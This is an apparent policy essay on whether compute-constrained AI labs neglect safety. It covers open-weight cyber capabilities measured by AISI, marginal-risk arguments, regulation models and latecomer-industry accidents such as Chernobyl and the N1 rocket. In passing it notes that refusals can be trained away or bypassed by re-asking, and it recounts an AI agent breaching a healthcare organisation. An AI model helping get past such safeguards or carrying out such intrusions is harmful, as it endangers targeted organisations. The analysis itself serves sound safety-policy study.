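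Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, said on a podcast that the drive to catch up with the United States had overshadowed safety and that most compute went into training models, according to tech360.tv's *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism*. The article is a secondhand summary that the site prepared with the help of AI, so Tu's exact words may have been different. His explanation is closer to the view that training crowds out safety work than to the view that labs do the safety work customers and regulators demand. Both can be right, because a lab short of chips has more reason to do only the safety work that someone requires.

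Other critics object to what the Chinese rules demand. China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models replied with statements about the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures and named no programs. That answer is safe from the regulator's standpoint, but it protects the state rather than the user. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, written before Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out, criticizes Chinese companies for not testing for dangerous capabilities before release and says the Chinese government already has the tools to make them do so. If so, the regulator is as responsible as the labs for the lack of testing.

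Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed a voluntary pledge in December 2024 that, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it, includes testing for severe threats. But companies do not have to keep the pledge to get a permit.

Foreign governments have used their power over sales more directly. More than ten countries have banned or restricted DeepSeek, according to tech360.tv. Italy's data protection authority acted over the company's handling of personal data, not the risk that its model might help an attacker. A lab trying to regain the Italian market would have to improve its privacy practices, but could do so without changing which requests its model refuses.

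### When a weak rule makes things worse

Developers rarely do all the safety work on a product themselves. One company builds a general model and another adapts it for, say, hospitals, so a rule that binds only one of them can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model this with a generalist, who brings the technology to a safety level g, and a specialist, who raises it to a final level s. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. In a simple version with an even split, their profits are:

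Generalist: s/2 − g²

Specialist: s/2 − (s − g)²

The squared terms are the costs of safety work, which rise faster the more a company does. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to safety, so the final safety level is 0.5 and each earns about 0.19.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the level it already had. Because the specialist now has to reach 0.49 with or without help, the generalist stops doing safety work. The specialist does all of it and makes a profit of only 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, and the product ends up less safe than it was before the rule.

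With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by carrying on as before, so the rule changes nothing. Above 0.5, the rule raises safety as long as both companies can still make a profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some weak rule on the specialist alone that lowers safety if both companies get a share of the revenue. Regulating both solves this. If the generalist has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without rules. Neither would do this alone, because each gains by leaving the work to the other.

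The result depends on the generalist's share of the revenue, which makes it hard to apply to open-weight models. A lab that lets a hospital software company download its model for free usually gets nothing from that company's sales. If the generalist's share in the example falls from 50% to 10%, the generalist adds only 0.05 to safety, and the range of rules that backfire shrinks to between 0.475 and 0.5. With no share, the generalist does no safety work for the specialist's sake, so there is none for a weak rule to displace. The result applies better to paid access, because the lab earns more when the specialist's product sells.

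Another of the model's assumptions is that the specialist can add safety but can't remove it. This fails for open weights, because someone who downloads them can train away the refusals. Many users of open weights also aren't companies that a regulator could find. But labs train these models for their own chatbots too, and downloaded copies come with whatever safety that training produced.

China's filing rules apply to whoever offers a service to the public. A lab with its own chatbot has to comply for that service, but the rules don't cover a company abroad that runs the downloaded weights for foreign users. The EU regulates both general-purpose models and many of the systems built on them, which is closer to what Laufer and colleagues recommend. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third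 of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes far less.

### Safety work that no rule required

In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Chinese rules described above didn't require this, and a delay is a disadvantage for a company that relies on open weights to reach users. It is the clearest case so far of one of these labs doing more than it legally had to.

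The demand account can still explain it, because a lab that depends on permits may act on a regulator's worries before they become rules. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* shows that China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and AI-assisted biology by early September. Z.ai may also have feared what customers or foreign governments would do if attackers used its model. But unwritten demands can explain almost anything a lab does, so the account is easier to test where demands are explicit. If it is right, Chinese labs should do better on the content their regulator checks than on dangerous capabilities, and Mistral should test the models that fall under the EU's stricter duties more thoroughly than those that don't.

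## The view that a developer behind the frontier needs less safety work

A lab might also skip safety work because it thinks the work is unnecessary. If a competitor already sells a model that is better at everything, a weaker one seems to give an attacker little they couldn't get elsewhere. The leaders publish many of their safety methods, so a follower doesn't have to invent its own. Others have also tested models about as capable as the follower's next one, so it has a fair idea of what to expect. On this view, a constrained lab that tests less than OpenAI does is sensibly avoiding duplicate work.

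The argument is strongest for dangers that would appear first at the frontier, such as loss of human control. The Moonshot technicians who saw no great need to study superintelligence made a version of this argument. It is weakest for the hijacking of agents, because a better agent elsewhere doesn't help a user whose own agent leaks passwords. Most of the published debate is about misuse, which falls in between.

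### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what was already possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) used this idea to analyze open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They asked anyone who warns about open release to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defenses, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. They applied this test to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was insufficient to establish how much risk open models add.

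The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same idea in a July 2024 report, which advised the government to monitor open weights but not restrict them for now. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that month that the starting point should be whether a model can do more harm than information anyone can quickly find with a search engine. Defenders of open release also point out that users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt a model to their needs, and that some kinds of safety research require access to the weights.

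OpenAI used this argument in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss, a model weaker than its best closed ones. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained copies of gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. These copies still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and they didn't go far beyond other open models. The results helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss. A weaker model can therefore pass a marginal-risk test, but OpenAI had to do a good deal of safety work to find out that this one did.

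### What was already possible?

The result of such a test depends on the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers want to break into companies. Attackers who get useful help from the best closed model succeed 60% of the time, but its safeguards allow only 100 of them to get that help. The other 900 use older tools and succeed 5% of the time. Together they make 60 + 45 = 105 break-ins.

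Now a trailing lab publishes a model that succeeds 30% of the time, and the 900 attackers who weren't using the closed model switch to it. The total number of break-ins rises by 225, to 60 + 270 = 330, even though the new model is only half as good as the best one. If the closed model had no safeguards, all 1,000 attackers would already be using it and the weaker release would add no break-ins.

The existence of stronger models reduces a developer's need for safety work only if attackers can use those models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried eight times would get through at least once about half the time, so OpenAI also monitors users and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.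 Anthropic says it disrupted a cyber espionage campaign in November 2025, which it could do because it controlled access to the model.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as to get past those of a model released six months earlier. An attacker who downloads open weights can avoid most of that effort. In *Import AI 465*, Clark observes that most ideas about AI safety policy assume a small number of companies that control access to their models, and that releasing a model as strong as Kimi K3 undermines that assumption. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but he also expects open models to bring a wide range of benefits.

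A lab can get a much smaller number by comparing its model with other open models. If the 900 attackers could already download one that succeeds 28% of the time, the new release adds only 18 break-ins. But ten releases that each raise the success rate by 2.5 percentage points would bring the rate from 5% to 30%. Each developer could truthfully say its model added only about 23 break-ins, even though the ten releases together added 225.

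A lab with the most capable open model also can't justify doing less safety work by pointing to other open models. Compute-constrained developers made both GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model at hacking when AISI tested it in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3, which according to The Decoder then overtook it.

### How far open models trail at hacking

A lab that is six months behind the frontier overall may be less far behind in a particular skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag in hacking, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

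The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in software, exploiting websites and breaking encryption. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. For both kinds of test, AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

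| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones falls outside the four-to-seven-month estimate, so the estimate describes the best open model better than open models in general. AISI considers the larger gap on the ranges weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

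Lawfare describes an earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 that found a similar pattern. The model was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws than the leading models of its time, released one to two months earlier.

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, released two months later, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that closed models made in April. The trailing labs can fairly say that their models were much weaker than the best at carrying out complete attacks.

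But GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were also much cheaper than Opus. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. V4-Pro sometimes refused the short tasks, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

### From coding to hacking

In late 2025, open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months overall, according to external data in AISI's trends report, and by six to ten months in hacking, according to AISI's own tests. By the summer of 2026, the hacking gap was four to seven months, while CFR cited estimates of a seven-month American lead overall. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different tests, but it suggests that the trailing labs were catching up faster in hacking than in general ability.

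Their concentration on coding probably explains some of this, because an attacker's agent has to read unfamiliar software, write programs, run them and work out why they failed. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, argues that recent gains in hacking follow a long-term trend and points to steady progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026, which was about right. But two skills can improve together without one causing the other, and Kimi K3's low score on developing exploits shows that a strong coding model can still be mediocre at hacking.

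AISI couldn't tell whether the open models stalled on its ranges because they lacked hacking skill or because they were bad at carrying out long plans. The second explanation would be more worrying for the future, because customers want coding agents that can finish long tasks, so the labs are already working hard on that weakness.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) proposes evaluating and controlling specific high-risk capabilities instead of judging a model as a whole. Under this approach, a lab that specializes in coding would test its models for hacking ability even if they trail the frontier in everything else.

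### What attackers used in the fall of 2026

In an earlier forecast, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, called it "almost certain" that most hacking groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software built for testing a network's defenses with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models.

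Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel." The AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and they were noisy, which made them easy to detect. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

This gives defenders of the trailing labs some support, but marginal risk includes more than new kinds of attack. The agency also said that the tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run on a large scale. If a familiar attack hits ten times as many hospitals, it does more harm. We can't tell from the warning how much of the rise came from open models, because it mentions them together with resold access and gives no figures for either.

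*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) gives more direct evidence. The security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. Its analyst Eric Loui said that even older open models such as DeepSeek's can become powerful hacking tools with good software around them, and that their safeguards "are easy to overcome." In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an agent for a way in. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organization's software handled database commands.

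These groups chose older models when much stronger ones existed, which suggests that a weaker model still adds something. The gain is probably greatest for people with little skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that agents can now write and run attack scripts on demand. In its tests, one model saved time and money by building on a different model's progress against the same target, so a weak model may be able to finish an attack that a stronger one started.

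### Borrowing from the leaders

A developer behind the frontier can get a lot of safety work for free. Anthropic has explained how to train a model to criticize and revise its own answers according to written principles. Meta has released Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and answers, and AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. A lab that starts from these avoids many failed experiments.

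A developer behind the frontier still has to train its own model, attack it to find what fails, and repeat. OpenAI describes using intensive automated testing to find ways around its safeguards, then improving the safeguards against them. Another developer can quickly read about this process, but still needs chips and staff to carry it out. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind in safety, although Z.ai could read the same papers as other developers.

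Many of the leaders' methods, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, also don't work for open-weight models. An open-weight developer needs protection that survives when someone alters the model, and the leaders have less reason to develop it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested one approach, removing text about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, but could still use it if a prompt included it. The same approach would be harder for hacking, because a lab that wants a good coding model can't remove everything an attacker would find useful.

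Tests of earlier models help predict what a new one can do, but someone has to find out which earlier model it resembles. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but scored below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Its developer couldn't have predicted this from a coding score. A model's abilities can also grow after release, as other people write better software for running it as an agent. According to AISI's trends report, the best such software in late 2024 raised average success on a coding test by almost 40% over a basic setup. A closed developer can respond by tightening its safeguards, but an open one can't change the copies people already have.

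### What defenders can do with six months

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare. Organizations with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model.

The latest such period has just begun. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest cyber range, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*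 (2026). The NCSC forecasts that open models will likely reach comparable ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a six-month lag would give defenders until mid-May. Searching for weaknesses can be quick and cheap. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a month-long British government trial in which nine public bodies used AI models to examine their own systems. The tokens cost £13,000, about £1,400 per organization, and the government fixed all the critical weaknesses the models found.

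Repairs may take longer. Suppose a software company spends its first month with a new model finding 1,200 flaws, then fixes 200 a month. If L is the lag in months and a is the number of months the company waits for access to the model, the number of flaws left when an open model catches up is:

1,200 − 200 × (L − a − 1), or zero if the result is negative

| Lag | Flaws left with immediate access | Flaws left with access after two months |
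|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 600 | 1,000 |
| 6 months | 200 | 600 |
| 7 months | 0 | 400 |
| 10 months | 0 | 0 |

With a six-month lag and immediate access, the company fixes 1,000 flaws and has 200 left, which should be minor if it fixed the worst first. If it waits two months for access, it has 600 left. With a ten-month lag, the upper end of AISI's 2025 estimate, it would fix every flaw even after waiting two months.

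Some real projects work much faster than this. The Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a fix protects customers only once they install it, and a hospital can't always take a machine out of service to do so. In September, an NCSC official warned that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attackers who buy illegally resold access to a closed model also don't have to wait for an open one.

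If a trailing developer tests its model and finds it dangerous, it can give defenders more time by holding back the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. In the example, one more month would be enough to fix the last 200 flaws.

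## What latecomers in other industries specialized in and how they treated safety

A latecomer is a firm or country that enters an industry after others have established a lead. Economists have studied latecomers for decades, mainly to learn how some of them caught up, and accident investigators have examined what went wrong at a few. Their work can be used to test the three views of how scarcity affects safety work: that scarcity crowds it out, that developers do the safety work customers and regulators demand, and that a follower needs less of it than a leader.

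### How latecomers catch up

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, Gerschenkron (1962) found that countries that industrialized late in nineteenth-century Europe differed from the leaders in consistent ways. The more backward a country was, the more it concentrated on heavy industry, the larger it built its plants, and the more it needed special institutions to raise the capital. Gerschenkron therefore agreed only in a broad sense with Karl Marx's claim that less developed countries would come to resemble advanced industrial ones, as when Germany followed England into industrialization.

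Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, points out that a latecomer can't have more capital than the leader across its whole economy, but can have more in a few plants or industries. A country short of capital can do this if it neglects other things. German steelmakers built new works at the largest efficient size, while British firms had already paid for smaller ones. In the 1890s, new British plants were a quarter to a third the size of their German competitors. Latecomers were slower to master machine tools, which required highly specialized skills.

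Carlota Perez and Luc Soete argued in 1988 that latecomers get their best chance, a "window of opportunity," when a new technology appears. *Economics of technological leapfrogging* (Lee, 2019) summarizes their reasons. Nobody has yet built specialized equipment for the new product, so companies make it in small volumes and a newcomer doesn't need a large plant. No company dominates the field, so anyone with access to the knowledge can compete. The leaders also have money tied up in the old technology.

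Keun Lee, an economist at Seoul National University, and Chaisung Lim described three routes for latecomers in 2001.

| Route | What the latecomer does | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the path | Adopts old technology and develops it in the same order as the leader, but faster | Old technology is cheap and its owners will sell it | The latecomer can compete only at the low end of the market |
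| Skipping stages | Goes straight to the technology the leader uses now | It can match the leader's productivity while paying lower wages | The leader may refuse to license the technology |
| Creating a path | Adopts a new technology before the leader does | The new technology may eventually be much better | It is costly and unreliable at first, and may turn out to be the wrong choice |

South Korea's television makers took the third route. In 1989, the government brought together 17 companies, research institutes and universities to develop high-definition television. Japanese companies led with an analogue system at the time. In 1990 an American company demonstrated a digital system, and the Korean group switched to digital. The United States hadn't yet chosen a standard, so the group assigned different companies to different candidate standards. LG also bought 15% of Zenith, an American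 company with digital television technology, and later bought the rest.

The Korean group reduced the risk of choosing the wrong technology by paying for several attempts at once. An AI lab with enough compute for only one or two large training runs can't do the same.

### Why fast-changing technologies suit latecomers

Lee's best-known claim is that countries trying to catch up should specialize in technologies with a short "cycle time," in which new knowledge quickly replaces old. Latecomers to these technologies have less to learn and fewer of the leader's patents to license, and new openings come up more often. In *Capability Failure and Industrial Policy to Move beyond the Middle-Income Trap*, Lee (2013) contrasts semiconductors, which have a short cycle, with pharmaceuticals, which have a long one.

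Patents provide a way to measure this. Each patent cites earlier ones it builds on, and its cycle time is the average number of years between its application and theirs. Suppose a company applies for a chip patent in 1995 and cites patents from 1993, 1991 and 1989. The gaps are two, four and six years, so the cycle time is four years. If a drug patent from the same year cites patents from 1985, 1980 and 1975, the cycle time is 15 years, and a newcomer has much more old work to master.

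Lee tested the claim on companies, industries and countries:

- Korean companies specialized in shorter-cycle technologies than American ones, and those technologies went with higher profits.
- Latecomers caught up more often in industries with short cycles.
- The cycle times of patents from South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore began to shorten significantly in the mid-1980s, and shorter cycles went with faster growth in these economies.

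But in rich countries and the other middle-income countries, growth was associated with longer cycles. So the national evidence supports the claim only for the four economies whose success it was meant to explain. Lee also acknowledges that choosing semiconductors over pharmaceuticals is a judgment made with hindsight.

Patents can also show when a latecomer stops copying. Lee (2024), in *Coevolution of Firms with Sectoral, Regional, and National Systems*, compares Samsung with Sony, Hyundai with Mitsubishi Motors, and Huawei with Ericsson. In each pair, the latecomer cited the leader's patents less over time and its own patents more. Samsung passed Sony in number of patents in 1995 and in sales in 2004. Huawei passed Ericsson in patents in 2007 and in sales in 2012. Lee concludes that a company can't overtake the leader by imitation alone. But the study includes only latecomers that succeeded,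 so it can't show how many others stopped copying the leader and failed.

### Samsung's move into memory chips

In the early 1980s, Samsung was a family-controlled group with experience in consumer electronics and almost none in making advanced chips. It decided to invest heavily in DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Memory needs more capital than other kinds of chips but less design work, so memory suited a company that was better at mass production than at invention.

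The Korean government was skeptical about a domestic chip industry. A public research institute told it in a confidential report that such an industry needed a population of over 100 million, an income of more than $10,000 a head and a home market that bought over half the output. Japan was the only country in East Asia that met these conditions. According to *Making a Technological Catch-up* (Lee, 2005), the government also wanted Korean companies to start with the simplest chip, which stored 1 kilobit. Samsung skipped the 1-, 4- and 16-kilobit generations and went straight to 64 kilobits.

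Lee describes this as skipping stages. Shin considers the label misleading, because any newcomer has to skip products that are already out of date. Samsung took the lead years later without skipping a generation, by developing 4-megabit and 16-megabit chips at nearly the same time. This meant it was working on the next product while it caught up on the current one. Japanese companies had used the same method to overtake American ones around 1980. Before that, they had repeatedly caught up on one generation of chips just as the Americans released the next.

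Samsung specialized very narrowly. In 1989, Korean chipmakers still imported 97% of their equipment and 90% of their raw materials, and exported about 90% of their chips. Japan had developed its own equipment makers alongside its chip industry, but Korea didn't have the industrial base to do both.

Two risky technical choices paid off for Samsung. It moved early from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from. An 8-inch plant normally cost 1.4 times as much per wafer as a 6-inch plant but produced 1.8 times as much, which reduced the investment needed for a given output by about 22%. Samsung bought during a recession, when equipment makers offered discounts, so it paid only 1.2 times as much and saved about 33%. It also chose to build memory cells upward in layers instead of digging them into the silicon. Toshiba and NEC, then the two largest producers, chose digging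 and had to switch partway through development.

Samsung was also lucky. In 1986, the United States and Japan signed a trade agreement that effectively set a minimum price for DRAM. Prices normally fell fast as a generation of chips aged, but for three years they rose slightly, which helped Korean companies recover their early investments.

Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992 and the largest maker of all memory chips in 1993. It was behind in technology, but it had as much money as its rivals and concentrated more of it on DRAM. From 1988 to 1991, it invested an average of $396 million a year in DRAM, 2.3 times as much as Toshiba, the largest Japanese investor. Samsung could afford this because it belonged to a group with sales of $21.1 billion in 1987, slightly more than Toshiba's.

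The later history of memory chips also counts against a simple version of Lee's claim. Companies kept releasing new generations of chips, but Samsung kept its lead for at least the next two decades. It invested early in each new type of plant and moved new designs into mass production faster than its competitors. Rapid change gives latecomers more openings, but it also forces them to keep buying new equipment, and the leader can usually afford more of it.

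### What the theory predicts for AI labs

Under Lee's theory, a constrained lab should specialize in a field where old knowledge quickly loses its value. Coding agents fit this well, because developers replace their models within months and publish many of their methods. Shin's account predicts a lot of work on making the same kind of product more cheaply, as DeepSeek did with low-precision arithmetic and an attention mechanism that needs less compute. The two accounts together predict fairly well what the labs chose to build.

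Chinese AI research has moved beyond simple imitation. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the subjects of Chinese and American papers and found that the time lag between them had disappeared by 2018. It attributes China's fast progress partly to open access to papers and algorithms. China still trailed on measures of research quality, and a country can study the same subjects as the leader without having the chips to train equally good models.

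Samsung is a poor comparison for the constrained AI labs, mainly because their resources differ. Samsung outspent the leader in its chosen product, but the labs spend far less than the leaders on research compute. Samsung could also buy the newest equipment at a discount, while American export rules keep the best chips from Chinese labs.

The AI leaders also haven't left an opening like the one Samsung found. Japanese chipmakers expected DRAM to become a low-margin commodity and began investing in other chips, which may have made them more cautious about building new memory plants. Anthropic, by contrast, built much of its business on coding. Old equipment doesn't hold the AI leaders back much either, because they can train a completely different model on the same chips.

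Catch-up theory barely covers safety, but the history of memory chips shows that latecomers don't always sacrifice quality. In 1980, Hewlett-Packard tested 16-kilobit chips from three American and three Japanese companies. Chips from the best American company had six times as many errors as those from the worst Japanese one. Japanese companies won customers by making chips that were cheaper and more reliable. However, Hewlett-Packard could count errors before buying more chips, but an AI lab's customers can't easily measure the risk of misuse before they buy.

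### Industries where failure can kill

Industries whose accidents kill people offer a closer comparison, but their best-known cases are a biased sample. Disasters lead to inquiries, trials and books, while a latecomer that tests its product properly and has no accident gets little attention. Catch-up research has the opposite bias because it mostly covers companies and countries that succeeded. The cases below can show how a shortage leads a latecomer to drop a safety step, but not how often this happens.

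#### The Soviet RBMK reactor

The RBMK was the type of nuclear reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986. The Soviet Union designed it in 1964–66, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, and also had a safer type, the VVER. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl who later led the Soviet regulator's inquiry, told Nuclear Engineering International that the RBMK got priority because the government wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas. Soviet industry could easily make the parts for an RBMK, he said, but couldn't mass-produce the large steel pressure vessels that VVERs needed.

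Steinberg knew the industry well, but this is one engineer's explanation given decades later. It explains the choice of reactor better than it explains everything that went wrong with it.

The RBMK used graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and water to carry away the heat. The water also absorbed some of the neutrons that kept the reaction going. If more of the water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and the extra heat made still more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* describes it as the reactor's most important characteristic. Other effects offset it during normal operation, but not in the conditions before the accident.

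Cost probably influenced some of the safety decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported in 1986 that more highly enriched fuel would reduce the steam problem but make the reactor more expensive to run. Some analysts speculated that Soviet officials had knowingly given up some safety to save money. The RBMK also lacked a full steel-and-concrete containment building, which international analysts said was very expensive but would have greatly reduced the release of radioactivity.

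A shortage of money does much less to explain the flaw in the control rods. Operators lowered these rods into the reactor to slow the reaction, but each had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the channel and briefly sped up the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore make matters worse at first, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

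Engineers discovered this flaw at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the chief designer told other plants about the flaw and said he would correct it, but made no changes. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had already revealed other weaknesses, but Chernobyl's operators didn't know what had happened there or why.

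On the night of the accident, the operators ran a test at 200 megawatts of heat after failing to reach the planned 700, with almost all the control rods raised. A power surge destroyed the reactor. Steinberg is confident that the surge began after an operator pressed the shutdown button. The IAEA's advisers say nobody knows for certain what started it, but that the descending rods probably contributed decisively.

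The Soviet Union began improving its other RBMK reactors within weeks of the Chernobyl accident. It sped up the shutdown system, added fixed neutron absorbers, used more enriched fuel and gave operators a display of a safety reading that had been hard to see. Some of these changes made the reactors more expensive to run, but the country could evidently afford them.

The IAEA's advisers put much of the blame on institutions. The Soviet authorities had approved the RBMK although it broke many of their own design rules, and the regulator was too weak to resist pressure for more electricity. Steinberg says the ministry behind the reactor had enormous resources and was completely immune from outside criticism. Scarcity helps explain why the Soviet Union built so many RBMKs, and perhaps why it built them without full containment, but not why nobody fixed a known flaw in the rods for three years.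 Similarly, basic refusal training takes so little compute that a shortage of chips doesn't excuse leaving it out.

#### The N1 moon rocket

In 1964, three years after the United States, the Soviet Union committed to landing a person on the Moon. It spent less on the effort and had no engine as large as those on the American Saturn V. Sergei Korolev, who led the project, had fallen out with the country's leading engine designer over which fuel to use, so he turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose company made aircraft engines. The first stage of the Soviet rocket, the N1, ended up with 30 relatively small engines, compared with five on the Saturn V's first stage.

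American engineers fired the Saturn V's complete first stage on the ground before flight. Soviet engineers never did this with the N1, because a big enough test stand would have taken too much time and money. They also couldn't test the individual engines that would fly, since the early version of the engine could be fired only once, so they tested a sample from each batch and flew the others.

All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed while the first stage was firing. None carried a crew, but the second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. Kuznetsov then developed engines that could be tested and reused, but the government stopped the program in 1974 before they flew on an N1.

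A full ground test would probably have exposed some of the problems. On the first flight, the system that monitored the engines mistakenly shut them all down after a fire, and on the fourth, the rocket broke up soon after a planned shutdown of its central engines. Both problems involved many engines working together. But the third rocket began to roll out of control because of forces in flight that a test stand might not have reproduced. The N1 is clearer support than the RBMK for the view that scarcity crowds out safety work, because its builders skipped a large and expensive test. Skipping it may not have saved anything, since each failed launch destroyed a rocket.

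#### China's high-speed railways

China began building its high-speed rail network in the 2000s with technology from Japanese and European companies, which Chinese manufacturers then adapted. It had plenty of money but little experience, and it was short of time because the Ministry of Railways wanted to open thousands of kilometers of track within a few years.

On July 23, 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signaling equipment at a nearby station. The equipment should have stopped any approaching train when the fault occurred, but it continued to show the track as clear.

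The government's investigation, published that December, found serious design flaws in the equipment and blamed the ministry for not checking it properly before allowing its use. It also criticized how railway staff responded after the lightning strike. The government lowered train speeds, ordered safety inspections and temporarily stopped approving new lines. In 2013, it abolished the ministry and separated the running of the railways from their regulation.

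The rush to expand is a plausible reason for the poor checks, but it wasn't the only one. The ministry both promoted and supervised the railways, and its head had lost his job over corruption a few months before the crash. China's latecomers could build safe railways when someone checked the work. Much of the rest of the network used the same borrowed technology without a comparable collision, and China went on to build the largest high-speed system in the world.

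#### Embraer

The Brazilian government founded the aircraft maker Embraer in 1969. The company couldn't compete with Boeing on large jets, so it built small planes for short routes and bought engines and other complex parts from foreign suppliers. Its first airliner, the Bandeirante, carried fewer than 20 passengers.

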